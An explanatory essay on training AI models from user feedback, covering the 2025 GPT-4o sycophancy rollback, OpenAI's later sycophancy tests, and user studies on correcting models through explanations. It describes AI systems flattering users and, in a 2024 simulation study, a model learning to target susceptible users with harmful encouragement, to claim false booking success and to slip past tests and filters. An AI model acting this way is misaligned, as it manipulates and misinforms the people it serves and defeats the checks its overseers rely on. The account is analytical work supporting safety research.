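OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the finished model behaves.

The April update added the signal from thumbs ratings and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI did not publish the weights or estimate each change's contribution, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

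A small example shows how the ratings could have this effect. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a café, and the business plan is weak. An accurate answer points out the weaknesses, and a flattering one praises the person's courage. The main reward signal gives the accurate answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Of the people who receive the accurate answer, 60% give it a thumbs up, compared with 90% for the flattering one. If *w* is the weight of user approval, an answer's total reward is

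(1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × approval.

| Weight of approval | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.66 |
| 0.35 | **0.73** | 0.705 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | **0.75** |

The flattering answer ranks above the accurate one when *w* exceeds 0.4. A change that raises *w* from 0.2 to 0.35 looks harmless when tested alone, and so does a second change of the same size, but together they raise *w* to 0.5 and reverse the order.

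No user in this example asked for a more flattering model. Each person rated one answer without seeing the other, and most of those who got the accurate answer were content with it. Users also rated the answers immediately, long before the café could fail. In its first account, OpenAI calls this a mistake and says the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

### Why the checks passed the update

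OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model. The users seemed to like the update.

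That result was weak evidence against flattery. The trial largely measured the quality that the new reward signal had trained the model to produce, so a flattering model was likely to do well. Participants in the film-review study had a similar problem when they checked their edits on the same 100 reviews they were using to tune the model.

OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before release. Some reported that this one felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The staff had been discussing that risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but the release process tested for neither. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.

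OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's unease against favourable numbers. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The choice would have been easier if someone had measured what made people uneasy, for instance by giving both versions a few dozen bad business plans and counting how often each praised them.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, improve its other tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

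The best evidence that OpenAI followed through on sycophancy comes from its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). During GPT-5's training, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a separate reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These figures are more convincing than the test scores, since a model trained against a score may learn to satisfy the scorer on test messages. Users' behaviour still influenced the system, because OpenAI trained the program that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question partly on which responses people preferred and when they switched models.

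OpenAI soon made a model warmer again in response to users. The forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* quotes its announcement that GPT-5 would now add small touches such as "Good question", because people had found it too formal. This time OpenAI had at least tested for sycophancy, and the announcement said that its internal tests had found no rise.

In October 2025 OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers the model that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, includes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model about these subjects. These tests can reveal problems that develop gradually, which a test of single answers would miss.

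The card for the August 2026 update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), repeats the simulated conversations but has no section on sycophancy. The table shows the percentage of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the figures do not reflect ordinary use.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
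| Self-harm | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The fall in the self-harm score between June and August was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses and that it would investigate the discrepancy. In April 2025, too, one trial had given reassuring results while another test gave a warning. But the 2026 trials measured harmful responses, which is a better check than measuring whether people liked the model.

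OpenAI has made its other tests more realistic too. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content, using a sample resembling real conversations. Its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from OpenAI's own internal use, although the evaluation covers far more than flattery. The public record is clearest on OpenAI's promise to announce small updates. By late October 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed separate documents for incremental updates to its GPT-6 models. It is less clear whether pre-release trials with volunteers have become routine, or how much weight thumbs ratings now have in training.

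Outside evidence about sycophancy is mixed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users still found ChatGPT as flattering as ever in September 2026, but the journalist's five tests suggested otherwise. Gubailovsky's Russian news report from November 2026, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown.

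Other companies' models also flatter users. After the GPT-4o incident, experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) warned that the whole industry faced this problem and that small fixes would not fully solve it. Simon Willison's weblog quotes Anthropic's finding that its model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Most such figures come from the companies themselves, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes how little is known about the behaviour of chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people.

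### Training on simulated users

Five months before the incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how far training on users' ratings might go. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. Language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10.

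In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs down. Training then made answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely, and the next round began with the changed model. The starting situations, about 128,000 in all, fell into four groups:

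| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a problem, as in therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as to keep gambling | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or talk the user out of the booking |
| Asking whether to try something risky | Advice followed by a pleasant experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
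| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made most users prefer sound advice and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. Each conversation included background notes, like those in a chatbot's memory, suggesting that the user was either easily led or independent. Even when the susceptible minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

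Training would favor a model that encourages only susceptible users because this earns the highest average rating. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 7. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that always gives sound advice averages 6.94, and one that always encourages people averages 2.14. A model that encourages the susceptible users and gives everyone else sound advice averages 7.04. That is only 0.10 higher than always giving sound advice, so a developer watching the overall score would see only a slight improvement.

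The model could learn to tell susceptible users from others even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in the person's favourite colour, so the model learned to use the colour. In another, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others. The model thus misjudged some people who would have preferred sound advice and gave them harmful encouragement.

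Common tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. A developer who relied on the scores might have thought the problem was solved.

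The simulation shows that if some users reward harmful answers and the model can tell which users they are, training can teach it to give them such answers without anyone intending it. It does not show how many real people rate answers this way. Some of the situations were deliberately artificial: the booking tool always failed, and risky choices tended to turn out well for the user. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to establish that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. They also trained mainly on users' ratings, whereas OpenAI combined the ratings with other reward signals that could limit flattery. There is also no evidence that the April version of GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people.

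Real users would still give a model more to exploit than paid raters usually do, because a user may reveal a great deal to the model before rating it. A paid rater normally judges someone else's conversation with the model, which gives the model no information about the rater.

### Safeguards and their limits

*LLM Hypnosis*, a paper presented in 2026, found that a single ordinary user's ratings could change a model's behaviour for everyone. Limiting how much one person's ratings count, as the median does when people propose weights, could reduce this risk. It would not have prevented the flattery in the café example, where everyone had one vote, or protected the 2% in the simulation, who had no more influence than anyone else. Bridging would not help either if people on every side like being flattered.

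Another safeguard is to have someone other than the user judge conversations before the model is trained on them. Williams and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but never reliably. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking at all, a subtler behaviour that the filter did not flag as harmful. The researchers recommend that developers also inspect conversations like those used in training, since general tests may never include the details that trigger the behaviour.

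Staged release means giving a new version to a few people first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this in April 2025, and the results of the small trial encouraged it to go ahead. If 2% of the population were susceptible, a trial of 1,000 people would include about 20 susceptible users, and in the rating example above their enthusiastic ratings would make the harmful model look slightly better than the safe one. So the first stage has to measure harm separately from approval and last long enough for people to notice the effects of the advice they received. In April, OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full release. A longer first stage might have revealed it sooner, but only if someone had read the conversations or listened to complaints as well as counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

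The incident provides better evidence for keeping the previous version ready. OpenAI could remove the flattery without knowing which change had caused it, and the old model was back about a day after the company decided to restore it. The new system prompt took effect even faster, but OpenAI says in its GPT-5 system card that such prompts influence a model's answers less than training does, so the prompt was a stopgap. Neither measure could reverse what people had already done on the model's advice.

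Withdrawing a model also becomes harder once people are attached to it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give users at least several months to switch models, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. A company that finds a fault after a few days can restore the old version with little disruption, but after a year some users may want to keep the faulty version.

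## Experiments on the people who give the feedback

Many of the people who gave GPT-4o's flattering answers a thumbs up were presumably honest about liking them, but their ratings probably still helped make the model worse. Experiments therefore have to measure how happy people are with a system separately from whether their feedback improves it.

### Five measures that can disagree

Researchers can measure the quality of people's corrections when they know the right answer, for example by checking whether someone has drawn a box around the face in a photograph. They can measure how the corrections affect the model by testing it on held-out data. To measure understanding, they ask people to predict or explain the model's outputs. They measure trust with a questionnaire or by recording how often people accept the model's answers, and effort by the time people spend or how demanding they say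 the task was.

Good corrections do not guarantee a better model. FIND's workers correctly assigned phrases to surgeons or nurses, but some of the model's gender bias remained. A person can also improve a model without understanding it, by trying changes until the score goes up. Higher trust is desirable only if the model is good, so an explanation that exposes a bad model should lower trust.

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) measured several of these things in the same people. They asked 70 people with experience of caring for diabetes patients, such as nurses and paramedics, to improve a model that predicts diabetes. Participants had 15 minutes to drop features, exclude some patients (say, those over 80) or let the program repair problems such as outliers. The program retrained the model after each change. One group had a dashboard describing the training data, another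 had one describing the model's rules and most important features, and a third had both.

Sixteen of the 18 people with the combined dashboard raised the model's accuracy, compared with half of the other 52. They also found the task more demanding than the others did, and they didn't trust or understand the model any more. In later interviews with 30 other healthcare workers, one who had raised the accuracy said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher".

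Even the gain in accuracy is uncertain. Participants saw the score on the test data after every change and kept the version that scored highest, so no held-out data remained to check that version. The film-review study had shown how misleading such a score can be. Bhattacharya and colleagues also excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for not finishing the survey or the task. If many of those 22 gave up while using the fuller dashboard, the 18 who remained in that group may have been unusually determined.

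### Simulated users, recruits and real users

Of the 15 studies in the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, seven used participants the researchers had selected, three used online crowdworkers, four used simulated feedback and one did not report its setting. In one simulation, the researchers mislabeled a random 10% of the training examples, and a program supplied the true label whenever an explanation pointed to a suspicious example. This simulation tests whether a method works when the feedback is right, but real people make mistakes, lose patience and get interrupted.

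Language models might imitate such people more realistically. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave an adapted version of the diabetes task to 14 models, including GPT-5.5, to see whether they would rank the three dashboards in the same order as the healthcare workers' results had. Simulated users can get such a ranking right even if their scores are wrong. Suppose one dashboard raises real people's accuracy by 4 points and another by 3. Simulated gains of 6 and 5.5 points would be too high but would preserve the order, while gains of 6 and 6.5 would put the wrong dashboard first.

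Twelve of the 14 models produced rankings that correlated positively with the human one. But three dashboards can be ranked in only six ways, and half of those correlate positively with any given ranking, so guessing would have produced about seven positive correlations. The correlation was clearly above zero for only five models. The human ranking is also uncertain, because Bhattacharya and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two simpler dashboards. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside user studies, not instead of them.

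Crowdsourcing lets researchers run experiments with hundreds of people, who make real human errors, but some participants are more careful than others. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) tests a method for recognising poor explanations, first on simulated users and then on ratings of 1,050 explanations by recruited participants, with five people judging each. On the participants' ratings, the method scored 0.64 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and its rivals scored between 0.39 and 0.53. To filter out careless participants, the researchers had removed anyone who flagged nothing as incorrect, which also excludes anyone who honestly found no fault.

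Real use shows whether people give feedback when nobody is paying them. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) describes a public website that recommended computer science papers and showed a few topics under each paper to explain the choice. Users could rate the papers, the topics or both, and they left 21,713 ratings of papers and 1,320 of topics. Part of this gap arose because users couldn't rate topics until five months after the launch. In the team's laboratory study, however, all 21 participants rated topics.

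In field data, people choose what to work on, so the groups that researchers compare may differ from the start. The same problem affected the evaluations of AI notes on X. Field data are also scarce. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen any wide deployment of systems that let people correct language models through explanations.

### Explanations with no way to respond

People may get annoyed if they see a model's faults but can't do anything about them. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *No Explainability without Accountability* with 178 online workers, who looked at 20 emails that a weak model had sorted into hockey and baseball. For half of the workers, the program highlighted the three words that had counted most. A third of the workers could not give feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the model's labels, and a third named three words that it should use.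 The model did not change during the session.

Explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, and the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback were therefore the most frustrated and least trusting. However, there was no statistical evidence that explanations frustrated them more than they frustrated people who could respond. In their comments, participants mostly blamed the model's mistakes, which the highlighted words had made more obvious.

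Compared with people who could not respond, those who named words trusted the model more but thought it less accurate. They also expected it to improve more, so they may have been expressing trust in the model they hoped to get.

Of the 60 people who gave no feedback, 53% still expected the model to correctly sort an email it had got wrong minutes earlier. Some believed such programs learn from their own mistakes.

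The researchers repeated the experiment with 180 other people and a model that was right about 94% of the time. This time, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. But people who had to name words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who got no explanations and couldn't give feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that designers should offer explanations together with a way to give detailed feedback.

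### Does correcting a model lower people's trust in it?

In an experiment published in 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues found that correcting a face detector made people trust it less and underestimate its accuracy, even when the detector improved. Other researchers found that people liked systems better when they could adjust them to their own taste. For example, people who could change the weights in a program that recommends academic citations judged the same recommendations more relevant.

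Honeycutt and colleagues suspected the difference depended on whether the feedback had a right answer. In the first of their three new experiments, people looked at three rounds of 30 pictures in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around the human faces. Some participants only said whether the result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and added missing ones. Some in each group believed the program learned from their feedback between rounds.

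In the other two experiments, a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each choice. Each experiment had three rounds of 15 passages. One group gave the program no feedback, another corrected the topic and rated the words, and a third could also change and reorder the list. The researchers had made the program treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as history words so that people would have something to correct. Each passage had one right topic, but people could reasonably disagree about which five words were most relevant.

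None of these programs learned anything, and each was right 80% of the time in every round. The table shows the results. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

| | Experiment 1: faces | Experiment 2: texts | Experiment 3: texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 computer science students |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | not significant | not significant (p = 0.43) | not significant (p = 0.23) |
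| Effect of feedback type on estimated accuracy | borderline (p = 0.050) | not significant (p = 0.39) | not significant (p = 0.42) |
| Estimated accuracy from first to last round | fell | rose | rose |
| Size of this change (share of variation explained) | 2% | 17% | 5% |

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting clear-cut errors makes people distrust a system and underrate its accuracy. Experiment 1 supports this only weakly. It found no significant effect on trust, and the researchers reported the borderline result for estimated accuracy as not significant. People who corrected boxes viewed the program's changes over the three rounds more negatively, but the type of feedback explained only about 4% of the variation in these answers. The clear drop in trust comes from the 2020 experiment, which also supplied the data for two of Experiment 1's four groups, so Experiment 1 is not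 an independent confirmation.

The text experiments do not prove that room for opinion protects trust, because they differ from the face experiment in several other ways. For instance, the word lists gave people some idea of the program's reasons, while a box only shows where it found a face. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity within a single task. A non-significant result also does not rule out a small effect.

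The three experiments show that people are poor judges of whether a program has changed. On average, they thought the face detector was getting worse and the text sorter was getting better, although neither had changed. In the text experiments, even people who gave no feedback thought, on average, that the sorter was improving. The perceived improvement was smaller in experiment 3, where the researchers varied the order of the rounds, so the particular order of the passages may explain some of it in experiment 2. People who rely on such impressions could stop correcting a model that still needs it, or keep correcting one that is fine.

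The evidence on trust already conflicted when Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni wrote their survey, and they thought it safer to collect feedback from developers or specialists than from users. They suggested that developers who need users' feedback collect it indirectly, or in a separate questionnaire that does not reveal that the explanations come from the product. This might preserve trust, but it would hide a fault from the people who rely on the system, who would also not know that they were helping to change it.

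### Good explanations first, or bad ones first?

People may also judge a model by their first few encounters with it. An earlier study by Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. If the same happens when people correct a model, the quality of their feedback could depend on which examples they see first. But the participants in that study chose what to look at and could not correct the system.

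Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested the worry in a correction task with 713 people. Each image contained one face, heavily blurred, and a box that supposedly showed which part of the image a classifier had relied on. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious. The researchers had placed some boxes exactly on the face, some covering a quarter of it, and some completely off it.

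In the first experiment, 359 people each judged the same 40 images, and only the order differed. The classifier's box was in the right place in 60% of the images. In the table, "quality" is the average share of the true face area that people's boxes covered. "Agreement" is how much their boxes overlapped with the classifier's on images where the classifier's box was wrong and the face was hard to find.

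| Order | Right boxes, first half | Right boxes, second half | Quality | Agreement | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 40% | 80% | 76% | 19% | 3.06 |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 75% | 24% | 3.11 |
| Worsening | 80% | 40% | 76% | 24% | 3.13 |

Quality was almost the same in all three groups. The clearest effect of order was on agreement, as people who saw many errors early were slightly less inclined to follow wrong boxes when they were unsure. (Someone who corrected every wrong box perfectly would still score 12.5% on agreement, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face.) The questionnaire on trust and perceived accuracy did not detect this caution.

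The second experiment tested whether impressions carry over from one session to the next. In the first session, 354 people saw a classifier that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. After a pretend update, everyone saw the same 40 images with 60% of the boxes right. Agreement with the classifier and trust in it were similar across the groups. Quality was 78% in each group. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

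These results make it less likely that the order of examples seriously damages feedback, at least in a task like this one. They don't show whether giving feedback lowers trust, since everyone in both experiments gave feedback.

Pesenti and colleagues also call the quality of the corrections generally satisfactory, but it was lower on hard images. In the first experiment, the classifier's own boxes covered 65% of the face on average. People's boxes covered 88% on easy images but only 62% on hard ones, slightly worse than the boxes they were meant to correct. They moved many wrong boxes closer to the face, but they also moved right ones away from it.

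Finding a face takes no special knowledge, and a box is either on it or not. A doctor who sees that a classifier relies on the edge of a lung has to decide whether that is a medical sign or an accident of the training data, which takes more than six seconds. First impressions may matter more when people have to work out what a model is doing, or when they use it for weeks. The experiments also do not show whether the corrections would have improved a real classifier.

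### Would more labels have done as well?

People who comment on explanations could spend that time labelling examples instead. EluciDebug's users did better per action than people who only labelled, but this advantage disappeared once those who only labelled had enough labels.

Lee, Downey and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on their website. The recommender is a neural network with no weight for "fairness" that a user could raise. When a user gives "fairness" a thumbs up, the program finds the 100 papers where the term is most prominent and averages the network's internal descriptions of them. It then adds this average to the training data as an imaginary paper that the user liked, and retrains the recommender.

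In the laboratory study, 21 people each used a version with topic ratings and one with only paper ratings. All 21 felt more in control with topic ratings, and 17 trusted that version more. The participants then rated new recommendations from both versions without knowing which came from which. There was no significant difference in quality, and the averages slightly favoured the version without topics. People may also have preferred the version with topic ratings partly because it included explanations, which the other version lacked.

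The researchers also retrained the recommender on data from 30 real users' feeds. The table shows a ranking score that reaches 1 when the papers a user likes most come first.

| Papers rated | Paper ratings only | With topic ratings added (4.4 on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.884 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.901 | 0.910 |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.913 |

Adding topic ratings to two rated papers helped about as much as rating three more papers, and adding them to five helped about as much as rating five more. So one topic rating helped roughly as much as one paper rating, though Lee, Downey and colleagues consider the comparison inconclusive.

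In a simulation with 20 image classifiers that each started with two examples, advice about parts of an image raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, and extra labelled images raised it by 8.2. When the classifiers started with ten examples, advice added 0.6 points and labels added 0.9. Advice is most useful when the training data are misleading, for instance when every cat in them is black, and more examples usually correct that without advice.

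Smith-Renner and colleagues found an advantage for richer feedback when they later applied their participants' feedback to the two email models:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After labels for 20 emails | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After three words for each of the 20 emails | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Both groups read the same number of emails, but choosing three words takes more work than choosing between hockey and baseball, so the groups did not put in equal effort. The gain came from asking people which words mattered, not from showing them the model's explanations. People who named words without seeing those explanations improved the model just as much, to within 0.2 percentage points.

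Explanations can make feedback less independent. When people had seen the strong model's top three words, 52% of the words they named were among those three, compared with 40% when they had not. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reports a similar effect among people who wrote instructions for a language model that labels data. Seeing the model's explanations sometimes brought their labels closer to the model's, yet they strongly wanted the explanations.

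Users of the paper recommender had the opposite problem of running out of feedback to give. Once someone had liked "fairness", the feed filled up with papers whose explanation was "fairness", leaving few new topics to rate. To address this, the researchers varied the topics shown, even though the program then sometimes left out the ones that had counted most.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) estimates that a crowdworker charges 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to mark the region that matters. With both kinds of feedback, its method needs at most a third as many images as with labels alone, and sometimes only a tenth when there are few to begin with. The paper concludes that the marking is worth the money. But if the 3.6 cents does not include the label, an image with both costs 4.8 cents, as much as four labels. Using a third as many images would then cost more than using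 labels alone, though using a tenth as many would cost less than half as much.

Such estimates still cover only part of the work, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni divide into producing explanations, giving feedback and updating the model. None of the studies in their survey measured the efficiency of all three steps together.

### What a convincing test would include

A lender could test whether its loan officers can find and repair faults in a model by giving them several versions of it. Some would have a known fault, such as relying on whether applicants gave a telephone number, and others would have no known fault. With the sound versions, the lender could measure how often officers "correct" something that was right, as people did with the blurred faces. Some faults should require knowledge of lending to recognise. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report the criticism that many studies use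 faults so obvious that simple text cleaning would remove them.

The models would have to change in response to the feedback, unlike those in the experiments on trust. The researchers should compare officers who correct explanations with officers who spend the same time labelling applications, and with others who name the features that matter without seeing an explanation. Another group could see explanations but be unable to respond to them. The researchers should also apply random edits of the same size as the officers' corrections, to see how much the officers' judgement contributes. The loan studies with lay users lacked this check.

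To test the corrected models, the lender needs applications that no officer has seen, including some from another branch or year. It should test both each officer's version and the pooled one, because the loan studies found that personal models could improve on a measure while the pooled model got worse. Officers should predict what their edits will do before seeing any results. Their predictions would show whether they understand the model or have only found a change that raises the score.

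To measure trust, the researchers need to record how often officers accept the model's right recommendations and how often they accept its wrong ones. They can add a questionnaire, but the face experiment suggests that it may miss small changes in behaviour. They should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter and recruit enough people to detect it. Otherwise, a finding of "no significant effect" may only mean that the study was too small.

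Finally, the test should run for weeks during the officers' normal work, with feedback optional. Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and required people to respond. A lender also needs to know whether busy officers will still look at the explanations in the second month.
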